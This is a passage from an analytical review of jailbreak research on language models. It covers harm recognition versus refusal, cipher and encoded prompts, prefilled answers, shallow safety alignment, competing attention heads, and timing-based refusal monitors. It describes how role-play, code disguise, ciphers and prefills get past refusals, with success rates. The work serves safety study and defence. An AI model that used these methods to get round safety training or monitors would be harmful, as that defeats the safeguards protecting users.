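Late recognition explains only some jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues showed experimentally that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They also measured whether a model's internal activity on jailbreak prompts was closer to that for harmful or harmless requests, and whether it was closer to that for requests the model refuses or accepts. The jailbreak prompts as a group had moved towards acceptance, but some still lay firmly on the harmful side. For those prompts, the model had represented the request as harmful and the jailbreak had suppressed the refusal.

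The team turned the harmfulness measurement into a detector called Latent Guard. They tested it on persuasion prompts, which argue for the request instead of disguising it, that had already jailbroken the model Qwen2. Latent Guard identified 75% of them as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model. In most of these cases, then, the information was available inside the model before it wrote its first token, and the delay was entirely in acting on that information.

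The harm signal also remained largely unchanged when Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of models' parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They chose parameters that contributed most to harmful answers and little to ordinary ones. The models then complied far less often under jailbreaks, but they could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Recognising harm, refusing it and producing it therefore seem to rely on partly separate mechanisms.

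The meaning of the refusal direction is less certain. In the test where models had to reply "Certainly" or "No" to a question about harm, a model pushed along this direction generally still answered "No". A commenter on the researchers' post pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a model that was really refusing would decline to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallower level, by bringing out the words a model uses to refuse. Their evidence about harmfulness still stands, but the refusal direction may not represent a decision to decline.

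Chua and colleagues found that different kinds of jailbreak affect the two signals differently. They looked at successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and measured both signals before the answer began:

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a character | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

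Of the three attacks, the code disguise is the most similar to an encoded prompt, and only it made a harmful request look much like a harmless one on both measures. Both signals were also weaker during the answer than for the other two attacks. Other encodings may also delay recognition and leave a weaker signal for later detection, but one attack on a few models is weak evidence for this.

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across seven jailbreak methods and five models, successful prompts shift a model's internal activity towards that of safe requests, so that the model treats the harmful request as safe. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, but the two teams may have measured different things. The *JailbreakLens* probe was trained on ordinary safe and harmful prompts. A safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful ones, so the probe could have learned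 to detect the coming refusal instead of the harm. If so, it would classify a harmful request as safe even when the jailbreak had suppressed only the refusal.

### The range in which an encoding works

An encoding delays recognition only if the model can read it and its safety training doesn't cover it. Imagine that encodings could be ranked by difficulty, d. Let c be the hardest one that the model can decode well enough to follow, and s the hardest at which it still reliably recognises harm. An encoding then works as a disguise only when

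s < d ≤ c

Real encodings don't fall on a single scale, and nobody has measured s and c in this form. The inequality still helps distinguish two reasons why an encoded request may fail.

Above c, the model can't follow the request. Before cipher training, GPT-4.1 mini got none of the cipher questions right and answered none of the harmful ones. This limit differs greatly between models. GPT-4 could follow Base64 in 2023, but when Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 2026, none could read it.

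The upper limit isn't sharp. When Li and colleagues corrupted their cipher by deleting characters at random, Llama-3-8B became both less accurate and less likely to answer harmful requests. At 30% deletion, it got 2% of school maths problems right and answered 5.7% of harmful requests. When they instead inserted stray characters at the same rate, the model got almost no maths problems right but still answered 45% of the harmful requests. Human readers judged 37% of the responses to be coherent and specific to the request. Evidently, a model can start an answer with only a rough idea of what someone wants, even when it has lost the details it would need to solve a maths problem. A model's failure to solve problems in a cipher therefore doesn't show that it is safe from harmful requests written in that cipher.

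Below s, the model recognises the request and can refuse it. But an early refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised the request, as Haiku's reaction to spaced letters suggested. Zhang and colleagues wrote harmful and harmless requests in characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both, whereas in plain text it had refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would have scored the model as almost perfect, although its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

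The encoded prompts contained instructions announcing that the text was encoded, so Zhang and colleagues tried the same instructions with ordinary text. The instructions accounted for the loss of discrimination between harmful and harmless requests in two of the four models, and the characters used in the encoding accounted for it in a third. In another encoding, which Mistral-7B couldn't read, that model refused every request, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 86% of the harmful requests and only 9% of the harmless ones. Refusal rates for encoded prompts are therefore weak evidence of whether a model recognises harmful requests, unless the test includes harmless requests in the same encoding.

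### The cost in answer quality

Even a readable encoding may make the answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy jailbreaks cost. Since it is difficult and risky to check whether weapon instructions are correct, they made models refuse harmless questions in maths and biology, then used jailbreaks to get the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

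tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ original accuracy

The second accuracy counts only questions for which the jailbreak got an answer. Llama-3.1-70B originally got 93.9% of the school maths problems right. The highest tax was 91%, which means that only about 8% of the answers that attack obtained were correct. Other attacks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, so getting past a refusal doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. Attacks that succeeded equally often could also have very different taxes.

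The eight attacks in the study included no ciphers or acronyms. The closest was translation into another language, which lowered accuracy on the hardest competition maths by more than 40%. The same formula gives the loss from ciphers when applied to the harmless questions that Li and colleagues asked both in plain text and in cipher. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75% to 4.7% on school maths, a loss of 94%. GPT-4.1 mini lost 15% on a test of general knowledge and nothing on school maths or science questions. Gemini 3 Flash, with only harmless examples in its prompt, lost 7% on general knowledge and almost nothing on the other two. These questions involved no refusal, so the losses are due to the cipher alone.

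A weak model may therefore produce a long, harmful-looking answer that is mostly wrong, while a strong one may lose very little accuracy. An acronym that hides one word leaves the rest of the request in plain text, so it probably reduces accuracy less than a full cipher does, though none of these studies measured that.

### Whether stronger models narrow the range

Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that larger models could make mismatched generalisation worse. A more capable model can read more formats, which raises c, but s rises only if safety training also covers those formats. The researchers argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simple filter in front of a powerful model would miss any request that only the model could decode.

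Later evidence gives little reason to think that making models larger solves the problem. After cipher training that included some harmful examples, Llama-3-8B's rate of answering harmful requests was 64 percentage points higher in cipher than in plain English. For Llama-3-70B, the difference was 61 points. Nikolić and colleagues also found that most attacks reduced answer quality to a similar degree in models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so larger models didn't give consistently better jailbroken answers. The cipher results suggest that the larger model was no better at extending its refusals to a format it had just learned, but they can't show how c grows with size, because the researchers taught both models the cipher.

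The range may be narrowing among commercial systems for another reason. When Li and colleagues sent their cipher prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the service returned a refusal code and an empty message. Claude 4 Sonnet had answered prompts in the same format. The researchers attribute the change to filtering by the provider. Because the newer models answered none of the cipher prompts, the result doesn't show that they had become better at recognising harm in encoded requests.

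## Why an answer tends to continue once it has begun

Haiku's internal activity already marked the request as harmful by the time the model had written "To make a bomb,", but it wrote about 14 more tokens before refusing. Much of this delay in acting, t_s − t_r, seems to arise because the words a language model has already written strongly affect which words are likely to come next, and a refusal is rarely likely in the middle of a set of instructions. Safety training could in principle counteract this at every point in an answer, but in many models it mostly affects the opening.

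### Training that mainly changes the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined where in an answer safety training makes a difference. They compared the base versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, which have had only their initial training, with the aligned versions, which developers have also trained to refuse. For each of 330 harmful instructions, they obtained a harmful answer from another model and had both versions predict that answer token by token.

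At every token they measured how far the two versions disagreed about what should come next, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, this is how much more likely the aligned model makes a token than the base model does, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the tokens that the aligned model might write:

KL = Σ p_aligned(v) × ln(p_aligned(v) ÷ p_base(v))

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose an answer can open only with "I", for a refusal, or "Sure", for compliance. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the KL divergence is about 1.76. If the two models give identical probabilities a few tokens later, the divergence there is zero, and safety training has made no difference at that point.

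In both Llama and Gemma, the aligned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when the two models' predictions were similar. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment.

A further experiment showed why such training can look adequate. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model not trained to refuse can therefore finish a refusal once it has the first few words, so safety training only has to teach the model those words for it to do well in an ordinary test.

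The probability of a whole answer makes the same point. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if every other factor is still 1. In that case the model would never start the harmful answer itself, but it would still complete the answer if given the beginning.

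Qi and colleagues tested how easily a harmful answer continues once begun by prefilling its first tokens and letting the aligned model Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. When asked directly, the model gave almost no harmful answers. With five tokens supplied, it gave them 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0%. The first five tokens made far more difference than the next 35. Even after 40 tokens, about 43% of the continuations were not harmful, so most of the protection lies in the first few tokens, but some remains further in.

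The weakness persists in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent Chinese model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a test for the research organisation FAR.AI in which the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% when the testers supplied the opening of the answer.

Qi and colleagues traced the problem to the examples that models learn from. People who write sample answers for training normally refuse a harmful request at once, and they have no reason to write half of a harmful answer and then back out. Developers also train models on feedback about the models' own answers. But a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the feedback hardly ever penalises it for continuing one.

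In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described shallow alignment as the known state of current models. Its training method makes a model assess the request and commit to a decision before replying, which spreads the KL divergence over the whole assessment. Shallow alignment therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model, so not every language model must have it.

### Why a predictable token teaches the model little

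Training examples do contain late tokens, since a refusal can run to hundreds of them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why those tokens have so little effect. Their explanation starts from autoregressive consistency, which they define for a base model and a set of texts. The model has this property if, for every text and any positive number ε, however small, there is a position t_c after which it gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε:

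p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

With ε = 0.01, every token after t_c must have a probability above 99%. Lyu and colleagues assume that this holds for the texts used in safety training, which pair harmful requests with refusals or harmful answers. They are assuming that the base model can predict the rest of either kind of answer once it has seen the beginning.

The next step concerns how a model produces probabilities. It first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and a function called softmax converts the scores:

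p_i = exp(z_i) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training can change the probabilities only by changing the scores, and a probability close to 1 barely changes when its score does. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p. A slight change in either score raises or lowers each probability at the rate p(1 − p). The sum of the squares of these four rates, known as the squared norm, is 4p²(1 − p)², which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0004 when p is 0.99. Adding 0.1 to a token's score would raise its probability from 50% to about 52.5%, but only from 99% to about 99.1%.

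Lyu and colleagues prove a limit for a vocabulary of any size. If p is the probability of the near-certain token, then

squared norm ≤ 1 − p² < 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

The proof of the first inequality treats the rates as a matrix and shows that its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. The squared norm is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the sum of the eigenvalues. That sum equals 1 minus the sum of all the squared probabilities, so it is at most 1 − p². With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.02, well above the 0.0004 in the two-token example.

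Training adjusts the model's parameters, and these affect the probabilities only through the scores. Let C be an upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to the parameters. The probabilities at a near-certain token then respond by less than C√(2ε). The usual training loss for a token is −ln p, and its gradient, which sets the direction and size of the adjustment, is smaller than

C√(2ε) ÷ (1 − ε)

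This is about 0.14C when ε = 0.01.

When a base model is trained to answer a harmful question with "I cannot help with that request," the first tokens produce large gradients because the model gave them low probability. After "I cannot help with", the model already gives high probability to something like the remaining words, so they produce small gradients. Training therefore mainly changes whether the model starts a refusal. The later tokens of a harmful answer are also predictable once it has begun, so this training barely changes their probabilities. If the model begins a harmful answer anyway, it continues much as the base model would.

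The argument covers two common training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example refusals. In direct preference optimisation, it learns to make a refusal more likely relative to a harmful answer to the same request. Direct preference optimisation also trains on the harmful text, but only the early tokens of that text produce large gradients.

### How far the proof reaches

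A full course of training is harder to analyse than a single small adjustment because each adjustment can make the later tokens slightly less certain, which allows the next one to affect them slightly more. Lyu and colleagues track this growth in ε and prove that, under certain conditions, the later probabilities still end up close to those of the base model.

The theorem's conditions are fairly demanding. The base model must have autoregressive consistency on the training texts. There must be a fixed limit on how strongly the scores respond to changes in the parameters, as well as limits on the size of the loss gradient and the second derivative of the probabilities. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, must be small, and smaller still if training takes more steps. The theorem therefore covers training that changes the model only a limited amount overall. It also assumes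 that training succeeds at the opening tokens, so it explains why the rest of the answer doesn't change but not how well the model learns to start a refusal.

This theorem doesn't establish that the opening dominates, for two reasons. First, the definition doesn't limit how late t_c can be. Any answer of finite length satisfies it if t_c lies beyond the last token, so the result matters only when certainty sets in early. Second, small gradients can add up. The limit of 0.14C per token allows a refusal with 300 near-certain tokens to have a combined late gradient of about 43C. The real total may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't rule out a large one unless ε is tiny.

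Lyu and colleagues measured how certain base models become. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. For both kinds of answer, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5, well below 1. With p = 0.5, ε would have to be at least 0.5, so the limit 2ε would be at least 1. The squared norm in the two-token example can never exceed 0.25, so a limit that high does not constrain it.

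Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that these results support only a soft version of their assumption. They point out that 0.5 is high for one exact token, because ordinary language offers many ways to say the same thing. The average may also combine near-certain tokens with open choices. In Haiku's answer, the tokens were near-certain inside the list of materials, but the choice was much more open after the full stop. If this is typical, momentum varies from token to token within an answer, and a refusal is most likely where it weakens.

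Qi and colleagues had already measured gradients at different token positions in the opposite situation, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with harmful requests. The first few tokens of the answers had much higher losses and larger gradients than the rest, as one would expect if surprising tokens dominate learning. This also means further training can quickly undo shallow alignment. Six training updates raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

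*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) explains the concentration on early tokens differently. It argues that the model learns less from late tokens because of their position, whether or not it could predict them. On this account, an early token influences every prediction after it, so many parts of the loss adjust the parameters behind it, while a late token contributes only to its own part. The paper also argues that the training signal weakens as it passes through the longer chains of computation behind late tokens.

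Late tokens that the model doesn't expect could help separate the two explanations. They should produce strong learning if predictability matters most, but little if position does. As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained a model on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. These refusals supply unexpected late tokens, and training on them did change the model's predictions well beyond the opening. That favours predictability, though position could still contribute.

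### Momentum in the middle of an answer

If a model tends to extend whatever it has just written, it should continue harmful text wherever that text appears in an answer, not only at the opening. Lyu and colleagues tested this by putting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B then abandoned the refusal and continued the harmful text in more than 75% of cases. The scoring was crude, because it counted a success whenever the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. An answer that moved on to something harmless would also have counted.

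Even with some allowance for that, the result complicates the idea that an answer stays on one course. On a simple view of momentum, the earlier refusal should have protected the model, because it was also part of the text. Apparently a few recent tokens can outweigh many older ones. For the timing gap, the position of the first refusal is therefore a reliable value of t_s only if the model doesn't later resume the harmful answer.

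### Attention heads that compete

These studies mostly examine the model's output probabilities. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts inside Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that favour continuing or refusing, focusing on attention heads. For each harmful request, they compared a prompt that the model usually refused with one that supplied the start of a compliant answer.

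They first used path patching to find heads worth examining. This technique copies one head's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on the other, leaves the rest alone, and measures how much the output probabilities change. Most heads in Llama made little difference, and those with the largest effects were concentrated in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 of its 32 layers. The paper's description of this step is hard to follow because its formula, read literally, would give the highest score to a head that had no effect. The later tests are easier to interpret.

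In those tests, Deng and colleagues switched off individual heads by setting their activity to zero. If this made the model answer more harmful requests, they called the head a safety head, and if it made the model answer fewer, a continuation head. They then zeroed or amplified several heads together. The results for Llama on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, were:

| Change to the model | Attack success rate, AdvBench | Attack success rate, MaliciousInstruct |
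|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 58% |
| Three safety heads set to zero | 34.0% | 75% |
| Three safety heads at 5× | 4.4% | 16% |
| Three continuation heads set to zero | 11.2% | 44% |
| Three continuation heads at 5× | 64.2% | 92% |
| Three random heads set to zero | 15.6% | 58% |

The zeroing results are partly circular, because the team sorted the heads by what happened when it zeroed them. Amplifying the heads is a more independent test, and it moved the success rate in the expected direction for both kinds. Zeroing three random heads had almost no effect.

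Scaling the continuation heads to five times their normal strength raised the AdvBench figure by 48 percentage points, but removing them lowered it by only about 5. These heads can push the model to continue, but most of its tendency to do so must come from elsewhere. That fits the idea that the whole network learned to continue text during its initial training. In related work, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small fraction of heads makes models that reason before they answer less likely to refuse harmful prompts.

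Safety heads have different functions in Llama and Qwen. Deng and colleagues tested both models with Zhao and colleagues' reversed question, in which "No" means that a request is fine. Llama correctly identified 89.0% of the AdvBench requests as harmful. Setting its safety heads to zero lowered the figure to 51.5%, and amplifying them fivefold raised it to 96.2%, so these heads seem to help Llama recognise harm. In Qwen, setting the safety heads to zero left the figure at 97.1%, while amplifying them fivefold cut it to 44.6%. The researchers conclude that Qwen's heads promote refusal, so amplifying them makes the model write "No" regardless of the question.

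Stronger safety heads might therefore help Llama recognise harm sooner and Qwen act on it sooner. The experiments can't confirm this, because Deng and colleagues limited the models' responses to 32 tokens. A model that began to comply and then refused at token 40 would have looked the same as one that never refused.

### What a prefill isolates

With an encoded prompt, it can be hard to tell whether the model continues an answer because it hasn't recognised the harm or because it has and can't easily stop. A prefill removes most of this uncertainty because the request is in plain language, so the model can recognise the harm before the answer starts. If it does, the whole timing gap is a delay in acting on what the model has already recognised.

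*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether models recognize the harmful requests that a prefill gets them to answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short affirmative prefill cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe on the last token of the prompt gave the requests that the model now answered an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The prefill couldn't have changed these scores, because it comes after the prompt, but the high scores indicate that the model had recognized the requests as harmful before it began to answer. Kwon found the same pattern in three other small models.

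Kwon then tried to restore refusals by adding the harm direction to the model's activity while it answered. The test covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the direction throughout this window restored refusal for 41% of the requests, and adding it only in the first half restored refusal for 42%. Adding it only in the second half restored refusal for just 6%, even at double strength. A refusal signal that came late in this window was therefore unlikely to stop the answer, much as Chua and colleagues suspected of the late signals they saw in Llama-3.1-8B. But the window was short, and Haiku did refuse after roughly 18 tokens, so we can't tell from this result what would have happened at the next sentence boundary.

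In a second experiment, Kwon tested whether the prefill suppresses a safety mechanism or just gives the model something to continue. Kwon prevented the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill. In the safety-trained model, refusals rose by 21 percentage points. Kwon then did the same to the base version, which has no safety training to suppress. Its harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, whereas blocking a similar amount of attention to other text left them at 64%. Most of the prefill's effect therefore seems to come from ordinary continuation, as autoregressive consistency predicts. Kwon also found a smaller effect specific to safety-trained models but couldn't fully determine its cause.

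Kwon found no single direction or component that cleanly controlled the decision, whereas Deng and colleagues identified a handful of continuation heads. Differences in model size and family may explain some of the disagreement. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because removing those heads had only a small effect, as one would expect if many parts of the network contribute to continuing.

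With an encoded prompt, unlike a prefill, the model writes the opening itself, because it has missed the harm or recognised it too weakly to refuse. The harm signal in the prompt may then be faint, whereas after a prefill it is at full strength. This difference probably affects how long the answer runs. When Kwon used a weaker prefill, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests, and the harm score predicted which ones it would refuse somewhat better than chance, at between 0.63 and 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If stronger recognition helps a model stop an answer it has begun, an encoding could lengthen both parts of the delay, by postponing recognition and by leaving a weaker signal to act on.

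The openings also differ. A researcher chooses the length of a prefill and can apply it to every request, including those the model would have refused at the first token. With an encoded prompt, an answer reaches the fifth or fortieth token only if nothing has yet triggered a refusal. The 57.0% that Qi and colleagues measured after 40 supplied tokens is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would continue after writing 40 harmful tokens of its own.

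## Measuring when refusal appears in an answer

Most jailbreak tests label only the answer as a whole, so their results can't show how long the delay between harmful output and its detection was or what caused it.

### Three failures with the same score

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) still reports it, alongside the rate of unsafe answers without an attack. The figure depends heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answer was. One of the three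 target models had often just translated the request back into English.

A better judge would still give no information about timing. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, point out that the same "success" label can cover three different failures:

- Refusal appears and is overridden. The model starts to refuse, or comes close to it, and then answers anyway.
- Refusal comes too late. The model declines only after writing something harmful, as Haiku did.
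- Refusal never appears. The model answers from beginning to end without any sign of declining.

The remedy depends on when refusal appears. A model that refuses and then complies anyway has to sustain its refusal, while one that refuses only after producing harmful output has to refuse sooner. If a model never refuses, it may not have detected that the request was harmful.

Labelling schemes often group answers that refuse and then comply with answers that comply fully. The rules in *WildGuard* (2024), a set of moderation tools, class both as "not a refusal". He et al. found that Llama and Vicuna models gave many answers of the first kind. In one example, the internal refusal signal was strong during the opening apology and faded as the model began to give instructions.

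A model can also override a refusal before it writes anything. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, took pairs of questions that differed in one harmful word and copied internal activity from the harmful question into the harmless one. Copying from the tokens just after the harmful word triggered refusals most often, and copying from the end of the prompt was less effective. Attack text added after the request can't change activity at earlier tokens, so a refusal signal may survive there even if the attack suppresses it at the end. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) similarly reports that in diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over repeated passes, refusal words often gained probability and then lost it before the model settled on an unsafe answer.

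### The margin between complying and refusing

Park and colleagues call their method Temporal Logit Observability. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method uses two fixed English lists, one of 26 refusal words and phrases, such as "I cannot" and "Sorry", and one of 21 compliance words and phrases, such as "Sure" and "Here's". Just before the model writes token t, the method averages the ten highest scores from each list and subtracts one average from the other:

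S_t = average compliance score − average refusal score

S_t is positive when the compliance words have the higher average and negative when the refusal words do. Subtracting one average from the other also removes changes that affect both lists equally, which matters because the two averages rise and fall almost together.

The first token at which refusal words lead is called t_cross:

t_cross = the smallest t ≥ 1 for which S_t < 0

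The method also records S_0, the margin at the last token of the prompt. Here are two invented answers:

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Answer B | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

In answer A, the margin first falls below zero at token 3, so t_cross is 3. It stays negative, and its average over tokens 1 to 7 is about −0.49. Because S_0 was positive and this average is negative, the answer has shifted from compliance to refusal, which the paper calls a sign reversal. In answer B, t_cross is 6, but refusal words lead for only one token. The average is about 0.91, so there is no reversal. Under a stricter definition of t_cross, which requires refusal words to lead for two tokens in a row, answer B would have no crossing.

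t_cross marks the point where refusal words first score higher than compliance words. It is not the t_s of the timing gap, because the answer doesn't necessarily stop there. Answer B could continue for hundreds of tokens after token 6.

### What the margin predicts

The study covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. The team attacked each model using three methods: a conversation that led up to the request over several turns, a computer-optimised string added to the request, and a fictional scenario. Each of the 12 combinations of model and method used 60 harmful prompts, for a total of 720 attacks. Llama Guard 3, a filter model, classified 285 of them as successful.

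The team then measured how well t_cross separates successful attacks from failed ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack has a later t_cross than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two successful attacks cross at tokens 42 and 4, and two failed ones cross at tokens 2 and 5, the successful attack crosses later in three of the four possible pairs (all but 4 and 5), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

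t_cross distinguished successful from failed attacks with an AUC of 0.784. The average margin over the first five tokens did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.771, and differed by more than one standard deviation between the two groups. The outcome can therefore often be predicted from the first few tokens, which makes sense if refusals begin in a standard way. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B opened with "I'm sorry, but I".

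The margin also reversed sign in 40.0% of failed attacks, compared with 7.7% of successful ones. But compliance words led on average in about half of the failed attacks too, so many failed attacks show no sustained refusal in the margin.

The figure of 0.784 comes from pooling all 12 combinations, which makes prediction look easier than it is. Some models and attacks have both higher success rates and later crossings, and these differences raise t_cross's pooled score. Within single combinations, its AUC averaged 0.679 and ranged from 0.519, close to guessing, to 0.987, in a combination with only five successful attacks. A simple refusal-keyword baseline scored lower than t_cross on the pooled data (0.748) but higher on average within combinations (0.702). The margin's practical advantage is that a monitor can compute it while the model is still writing.

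The labels are also uncertain. With two other judge models, the AUC for t_cross was 0.734 and 0.804. Two of the researchers labelled 240 answers by hand and classed 108 as ambiguous or partly compliant. That share is not typical, because they deliberately included many answers on which the automatic judges disagreed. Still, an answer that gives one harmful sentence and then stops would be hard to label.

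Park and colleagues also use the margin to compare attacks with similar success rates. They rescale S_0 and the average margin so that 0 corresponds to the average harmful prompt and 1 to the average harmless prompt in the same attack format:

relative position = (successful − harmful) ÷ (harmless − harmful)

The fictional scenario succeeded at similar rates against Llama (55.0%) and Qwen (58.3%), but the attack apparently proceeded differently in the two models. During the answer, successful attacks had a relative position of 0.84 on Llama, close to that of harmless prompts, and 0.31 on Qwen.

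The scale's "harmful" average includes the successful attacks, so the more often an attack succeeds, the closer its position must be to 0. The positions also don't correspond to the three failures, and the paper doesn't count how many successful attacks belong to each.

### Stopping an answer after five tokens

The team turned t_cross into a simple rule. If refusal words haven't led at any of the first five tokens, the system halts the answer and substitutes a standard refusal. When the rule fires, at most about five tokens get out. Overall, it cut the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect varied greatly between attacks. Adding up the paper's results for the four models gives:

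| Attack | Successes without the rule | Successes with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 139 of 240 | 8 of 240 |
| Optimised text | 105 of 240 | 45 of 240 |
| Multi-turn conversation | 41 of 240 | 41 of 240 |
| All | 285 of 720 | 94 of 720 |

The rule stopped none of the multi-turn attack's 41 successes. It halts every answer without an early crossing, so refusal words must have led at some point in the first five tokens of all 41 answers, as well as in the answers to the other 53 attacks that got past it. About a third of all successful attacks therefore look like cases in which refusal appeared and the model overrode it. In the other two-thirds, the first crossing came later or not at all, and the rule doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

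The false-alarm results give some reason to doubt that a negative margin indicates refusal, and therefore that these cases belong in the first category. The paper reports no false alarms on plain harmless questions, although it gives few details of this check. If the team applied the rule as written, refusal words must have led early in the answer to every one of those questions, even though there was nothing to refuse.

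This may be because the method splits each phrase in its word lists into tokens and ignores their order, so "I cannot" adds "I" to the refusal list. An ordinary answer that is likely to start with "I" could then score as leaning towards refusal. Some early crossings in successful attacks may be equally meaningless.

The rule raised far more false alarms on harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks, wrongly halting 46.0% of them. A second version also required S_0 to be below 6.3, since harmless prompts tended to start with a higher margin. This reduced false alarms to 12.6%, but attack success then fell by only 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. On Mistral, false alarms fell only from 45.6% to 44.4%. Its margins are generally lower, and even its harmless prompts had average starting margins between 3.1 and 5.3, so the extra condition rarely exempted them. Park and colleagues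 describe the rule as a way to probe the models' behaviour, not as a complete defence.

### Timing refusals of encoded prompts

None of the three attacks in this study was an encoding attack. A search found no studies that time refusals across a set of encoded prompts. Apart from the Haiku trace, the closest case is a plot by He and colleagues, which shows internal signals during the answer to one encrypted prompt but gives no measured delay.

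Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, come closest to measuring the timing gap, though for unencoded prompts. They define "refusal distance" as the number of tokens before a refusal phrase begins, and assume that all those tokens are harmful. This equals t_s − t_h with t_h set to 1, provided that the answer doesn't resume after the refusal. When harmful prompts broke off mid-sentence, open models tended to finish the sentence before refusing. This matches Haiku's behavior and suggests that late refusals at sentence boundaries aren't limited to one model or to acronyms.

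Both measures would have new problems with encoded prompts. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), which tests defences for models that read images as well as text, found that encoded prompts often lead a model to repeat the request without answering it. Its judge needed a special instruction not to count this as an answer. Refusal distance would count the repeated words as harmful. A five-token rule might halt the model before it had finished decoding the request, even if the request was harmless. The English word lists would be of little use if the model replied in a cipher.

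Refusal words are also a poor measure of whether a model recognizes a harmful request when the text is disguised. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave ten open models harmful requests in Arabic, first in Arabic script and then in Latin letters, as many people type it online. Refusals fell from 93.2% to 25.4%, but 64.2% of the answers to the rewritten requests were off topic and only 5.0% were on topic. Specific harmful content was rare throughout the study, so a missing refusal usually didn't mean a harmful answer.

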